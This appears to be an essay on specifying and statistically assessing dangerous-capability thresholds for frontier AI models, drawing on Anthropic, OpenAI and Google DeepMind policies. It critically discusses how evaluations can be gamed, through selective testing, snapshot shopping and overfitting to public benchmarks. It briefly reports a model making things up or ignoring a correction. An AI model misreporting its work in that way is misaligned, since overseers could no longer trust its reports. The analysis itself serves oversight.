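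Power, the chance of clearing a harmless model, is lower when the model must be cleared on several capabilities. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of being cleared on each of ten capabilities, and the tests are independent, it has only an 11% chance of being cleared on all ten. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power in each test, and about 2.2 times as many tasks.

If each capability has its own safeguards, the developer can drop some of them after a favorable verdict on just one capability. Limiting the total risk of a wrong clearance then requires a correction. For ten capabilities and a rate of concern of 1%, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of trials needed per capability, all without a success, from 299 to 528.

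Tests meant to rule capabilities in can produce false alarms, and one may be enough to trigger new duties for the developer. Correcting for the number of tests protects the developer but makes real capabilities easier to miss. With a threshold of 50% and a standard error of 5.5 points, the score needed to rule a capability in rises from 59.0% for one test to 64.2% for ten. A developer could raise the required score by adding irrelevant tests, so the evaluator should fix the list in advance.

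The Simes correction is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, but it requires tests that are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way. The evaluator orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether any is at most its position in the list times 5%/m. Suppose tests for ruling in five capabilities give p-values of 0.012, 0.018, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60. None is significant under Bonferroni because the smallest is above 0.01. The Simes test is significant because the second is below 0.02, which shows that the model has at least one of the five capabilities but not which. This may be enough if any one of them would trigger the same safeguards. But showing that at least one capability is absent would not justify releasing a model without those safeguards.

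Testing can require many more trials when a threshold applies to the highest pass rate across several environments, such as different kinds of computer network. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that if the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of environments. In that case, finding only the highest rate takes no fewer trials than estimating them all. If the environments overlap enough, the evaluator can use the same trials for several of them, and the total number of trials grows much more slowly.

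The same reasoning applies to snapshots of a model from different stages of training. If the developer has to clear every snapshot, it needs no correction. But if it tests eight snapshots, all exactly at the threshold, and releases any that it clears, the chance of clearing at least one is 34% when the errors are independent. The chance is lower when the snapshots share tasks, because an unusually hard suite lowers all their scores. The developer can apply the Bonferroni correction across all eight, or choose one snapshot and test it again on new tasks.

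## Writing a threshold that independent evaluators can assess

An outside evaluator can check a developer's verdict only if the developer wrote down, before the test, every choice that could change it. Twelve fields cover these choices, and a threshold that omits any of them leaves room for a dispute:

| Field | Dispute that the omission allows |
|---|---|
| Model version and elicitation | The developer tests the model without tools, and a critic adds tools and gets a higher score. |
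| Suite version, or class of tasks and how to sample them | One team uses the original suite, and another uses a version without the defective tasks. |
| Weights | The average over tasks is below the threshold, but the average over task groups is above it. |
| Trials per task and how they combine | One team counts a task as solved after one success in 10 trials, and another uses the mean. |
| Pass criterion and grader | One team accepts any program that passes the automatic tests, and another has engineers review it. |
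| Invalid trials | One team counts crashes as failures, and another discards them. |
| Target quantity | The developer's interval covers only the tasks in the suite, but the critic is worried about other tasks. |
| Interval method and level | A one-sided bound is below the threshold, but the upper limit of a two-sided interval is above it. |
| Decision rule | The interval includes the threshold. The developer says nobody has shown the capability, and the critic says nobody has ruled it out. |
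| Minimum sample | The developer claims a verdict from five tasks. |
| Corrections for repeated testing | The developer tries several suites and reports the most favorable result. |
| Release of per-task results | Nobody outside the company can recalculate the interval. |

Elicitation is the hardest field to specify, and it can change a score a lot. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same part. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

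The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but notes that they may need different prompts to find out what different models can do. A threshold can therefore specify the grader exactly and set only a minimum for elicitation, such as the tools and token budget that every team must provide. The network also advises evaluators to record each change they make when refining their protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

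### The 42-problem threshold, rewritten

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for its software checkpoint was a pass rate above 50% on 42 problems, averaged over 10 runs. The version below keeps the problems, the number of runs and the 50% cutoff. Where Anthropic did not specify a field, the entry is one of several reasonable choices.

| Field | Rewritten threshold | Did Anthropic fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and elicitation | Test every version that the developer may release, with and without extended thinking, after removing any training to refuse. Use the published scaffold and tools, with 1 million tokens per trial. Outside evaluators may add better setups before testing starts. | Partly. It tested several snapshots, in both modes where possible. |
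| Suite version | The 42 SWE-bench Verified problems on a published list. | Mostly. It gave the source, the number and the selection rule. |
| Weights | Every problem counts equally. | Yes |
| Trials per task | Run 10 trials of each problem. The problem's score is the share that pass. | Yes |
| Pass criterion and grader | The fix passes all the problem's automatic tests, in a published version of the test software. | Mostly. It used automatic tests. |
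| Invalid trials | Repeat a trial up to three times after a server failure. Count timeouts as failures. Mark a trial as unresolved if it still has no valid result or if reviewers find cheating. Drop defective problems for every model. | No |
| Target quantity | The population pass rate on similar problems from the same Python projects. | No. Its wording fits either target. |
| Interval method and level | One-sided 95% bounds from Student's t distribution, calculated from the problem scores. | No |
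| Decision rule | Rule the capability out if the upper bound is below 50%, and in if the lower bound is above 50%. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the developer treats the model as having crossed. | Yes, but it compared only the average with 50%. |
| Minimum sample | At least 40 valid problems with 10 trials each. With fewer, the result is undecided. | Yes, 42 problems and 10 runs. |
| Repeated testing | Evaluate each version once under each setup. The new duties apply unless the rule clears every version under every setup. | No |
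| Per-task results | Publish the passes, failures and unresolved trials for every problem. | No |

The published list is necessary because Anthropic's count of valid problems later changed from 42 to 45.

Two teams also need the same arithmetic. The bounds come from the same t formula as the earlier population intervals:

p̄ ± t × s / √M,

where s is the standard deviation of the M problem scores and t is now the one-sided 95% point, or 1.683 for 42 problems. Unresolved trials count as passes in the upper bound and as failures in the lower bound, so both bounds err on the side of caution. The teams compare the unrounded bounds with 50%, and a bound of exactly 50% leaves the result undecided.

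Claude Opus 4 averaged 39.5% on the original test. Under the rewritten rule, it would count as below the 50% threshold if the standard deviation of the 42 problem scores was below 40.3 percentage points. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing that standard deviation, and publishing the pass counts too would let others check it. With the borrowed correlation of 0.48, the standard deviation would be about 36 points and the upper bound 48.8%. Even then, if Anthropic had counted between four and eight unresolved trials as failures, counting them as passes could push the bound above 50%, depending on which problems they came from.

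The t formula has an advantage over the cluster bootstrap here because it always gives the same bound for the same data, while random resampling gives two teams slightly different bounds. With 1,000 resamples and a standard error of 5.5 points, the upper bound typically varies by about 0.4 points from one bootstrap run to the next. A threshold that relies on a bootstrap should therefore specify the code and the random seed.

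Two teams that run their own trials will also get different data. With 10 trials per problem and a correlation of 0.48, their average scores should be within about 4.8 points (two problems out of 42) of each other in 95% of cases. A larger gap suggests that their setups or graders differ, and they should find the cause before either reports a verdict. If the gap is smaller, they can pool the trials for each problem and apply the rule once.

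Anthropic did not draw the 42 problems at random, so the bounds in the rewritten threshold still apply to similar problems only if we assume these 42 are typical of them. Writing that assumption into the threshold lets critics challenge it before anyone knows the score. Anthropic could avoid the assumption by using the pass rate on this fixed suite, but would then need a separate argument that success on these problems indicates the capability.

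### Current thresholds compared with the list

The thresholds in developers' safety policies are much less specific than even Anthropic's original rule for the 42 problems. The table below covers three Anthropic thresholds from 2026, one Google DeepMind threshold from September 2025 and two OpenAI thresholds from April 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of the cybersecurity thresholds, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

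| Threshold | Model, user or setup | Tasks | What the model must achieve | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | User with basic technical training | Making and deploying chemical or biological weapons | Substantial help | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying new weapons | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists | "Functionally substitute" |
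| Anthropic, AI research | None | AI research as a whole | Two years of progress in one | How to measure progress |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | High-impact attacks | More expected harm than without generative AI | "Sufficient uplift", "severe scale" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Whole attacks, or finding usable security holes | Automates the work | "Reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Tools, and no human intervention for finding exploits | Finding and exploiting new security holes, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack | Working exploits or successful attacks | "Many", "hardened" |

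The wording of these six thresholds specifies none of the remaining fields: test suite, weights, number of trials, grader, interval and minimum sample.

More detailed wording doesn't necessarily make a threshold easier to assess. Until 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The revised version covers models that can replace scarce experts in creating weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19's. It also defines the team, the number of experts and the baseline, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier assessments would still hold. But the new version seems to require more help from the model while including less destructive weapons, so two evaluators could disagree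 about whether it is stricter. Neither version specifies a test result that would settle whether a model meets the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold because its February 2026 policy dropped the category.

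*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices their competitors already use. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and the scoring involved some subjective judgment.

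A developer could argue that a policy should describe the danger and leave the tests to later documents, because tests become outdated quickly. This is reasonable if the developer publishes the test rules before the results. Stein-Perlman complains that companies mostly do not explain what would change their minds. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what results would have shown that they had crossed that threshold.

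The law may also discourage developers from writing precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could enforce the rewritten 42-problem threshold more easily than a promise to act on "significant" help, because a company can dispute what "significant" means. A regulator could remove this advantage of vague wording by requiring every developer to provide the twelve fields.

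### Official and industry guidance

NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft covers several of the twelve fields. It recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings and consider publishing results for each test item as well as the average. It also distinguishes the randomness in a model's answers from the variation from sampling test items, which is the difference between the fixed-suite and population intervals.

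The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Commenting on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that repeated trials should be a basic requirement and that evaluators should report how much each task's result varies across runs. That would help with thresholds, because an outsider with the pass counts from repeated trials can calculate either interval.

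The international network's guidance builds on the NIST draft. It recommends running a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and comparing the automatic grader with human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who followed it would have well-documented data but would still need a decision rule.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under the safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible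 and to demonstrate internal and external validity, the latter meaning that the results also apply outside the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that elicitation must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting its tools or giving it further training.

The chapter also requires evaluations by independent outsiders. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so the second exemption needs a statistical definition of "comparable". If it meant only that two scores did not differ significantly, almost any two models would be comparable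 on a small test. A better rule would set a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways to assess a capability. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it considers safe. It can test for a bottleneck skill, such as laboratory work, the lack of which experts think stops most people from causing severe harm. Or it can simulate much of an attack, for example by giving novices a series of similar but harmless tasks and measuring how much more often they succeed with the model's help. The Forum recommends considering a deeper evaluation when a model's results are close to a threshold, phrasing questions in several ways, and separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it.

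A comparison needs a threshold for the margin between two models, a bottleneck test needs one for the pass rate, and a simulation needs one for the difference between two groups of people. The Forum does not prescribe any of these three methods and says that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be equally valid. Its report describes emerging practice among its members, so it gives developers useful options but does little to make different developers' verdicts comparable.

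### A common minimum for all developers

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it, which companies could make stricter but not weaker. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the minimum would be an amount of expected harm. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

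The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. Anterola and colleagues multiply this by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for a public service and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at an attack that causes $10 million of damage when it succeeds, and the model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. A fairly narrow 95% interval for the new success rate, from 2.2% to 3.8%, would give a wide interval for the added harm, from $20 million to $180 million a year.

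An attack with several steps increases the uncertainty further, because the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A five-step attack succeeds 33% of the time if the chance at each step is 80%, and 44% of the time if it is 85%.

Expected harm puts OpenAI's abilities-based threshold and Google DeepMind's harm-based threshold on one scale. It also accounts for how the developer releases the model, which a pass rate cannot do. But its inputs are much less certain than a pass rate. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence of AI ability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which does not directly measure success against real companies. They present their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little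 evidence to propose a number.

For automated AI research, they would measure the rate of AI progress, estimate its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They consider this workable now and say it covers all three companies' wording. These proposals all concern where the threshold should be, so evaluators would still need the twelve fields for any test used to estimate the chance of success or the rate of progress.

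### Numerical thresholds or expert judgment

Critics of numerical thresholds object that tests saturate. Anthropic's automated tests of AI research had roughly saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company turned mainly to staff judgment. Without a rule for retiring a test, a developer can also choose when to rely on its results. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic called its LAB-Bench biology test saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that they were below the threshold without repeating that caveat.

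A threshold can include a retirement rule, such as replacing the suite once any model scores above 80%. It can also allow for harder tasks as models improve. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, proposes fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty level at which a model's success rate falls to that value. METR's time horizon works similarly. Evaluators can add harder tasks without changing the rule, but someone has to keep writing them and ranking their difficulty.

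Developers can also optimize for a fixed test, deliberately or by accident. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a policy executive at the data company Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing better on them than on similar new questions. Scale makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this claim, but the risk is real for the 42 software problems, which came from public code. Evaluators can address this by keeping the tasks secret. In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The program will begin with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover most dangerous capabilities.

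If evaluators publish pass counts for tasks identified only by code numbers, anyone could recalculate the verdict while the tasks stay secret. An independent body would still have to hold the tasks and confirm that they match the threshold's description.

The most serious objection to a pass-rate threshold is that the pass rate may not reflect how dangerous a model is. The international network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators toward skills that are easy for a machine to score instead of the ones they care about. Irregular adds that danger often depends on a combination of skills. A model that can only write deceptive emails cannot attack a large company's network by itself, but it is much more dangerous if it can also exploit security holes and move between computers. A single average over all these skills would hide that change. Irregular instead lists the combinations of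 skills that would make an attack possible, sets a minimum level for each skill, and considers a model a risk if it meets every minimum in any one combination.

Expert judgment can consider all this evidence, including failures that no test anticipated. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings on a model, colleagues comment, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. For Claude Opus 4.8, the company described five cases in which the model did worse than a human researcher would, for example by making things up or ignoring a correction. These cases show that the failures happen, but an outsider cannot calculate an error rate from five chosen examples, and a company could probably find five for any model. The people who decide also work for the company that would bear the cost of new safeguards.

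Supporters of judgment can reply that judgment can also follow rules written beforehand. A developer could specify who sits on a panel, what evidence they see, what question they answer and how many votes decide it. Anthropic partly did this when it set numerical limits for its staff survey for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose 16 experts vote on whether a model can replace a junior researcher, and the developer wants to show that fewer than half of all such experts would say yes. If exactly half would, the chance of four or fewer yes votes is 3.8%, and the chance of five or fewer is 10.5%. With a 5% error rate, the panel can therefore rule out the capability only if at most four members vote yes.

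This calculation assumes that the experts judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. If their votes had a correlation of just 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so 16 votes would be equivalent to about four independent ones. If four independent experts all voted no, the upper bound would still be 53%. The panel should therefore include people from several organizations who vote before they discuss the model. To test the panel's judgment, the developer could mix in work by older models and by human researchers without telling the panel which is which.

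Prewritten rules thus remove much of the discretion from a panel's judgment, but the judgment is still harder to repeat than a benchmark. Another team can rerun the same 42 problems and pay only for the computing, while a second panel needs weeks of experts' time and may interpret the question differently. A pass rate is most useful for concluding that a model is below the threshold when it fails tasks easier than the dangerous activity, because no expert needs to interpret that result. Once models pass those tasks, the score provides little evidence about the danger, and a panel with fixed rules is the better way to assess it.

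A developer could publish both rules together and convene the panel only when the test fails to clear a model. The model would then have two chances of being wrongly cleared, so each stage should have an error rate of 2.5% to keep the total at or below 5%. For a panel of 16 independent experts, that lowers the limit from four yes votes to three.
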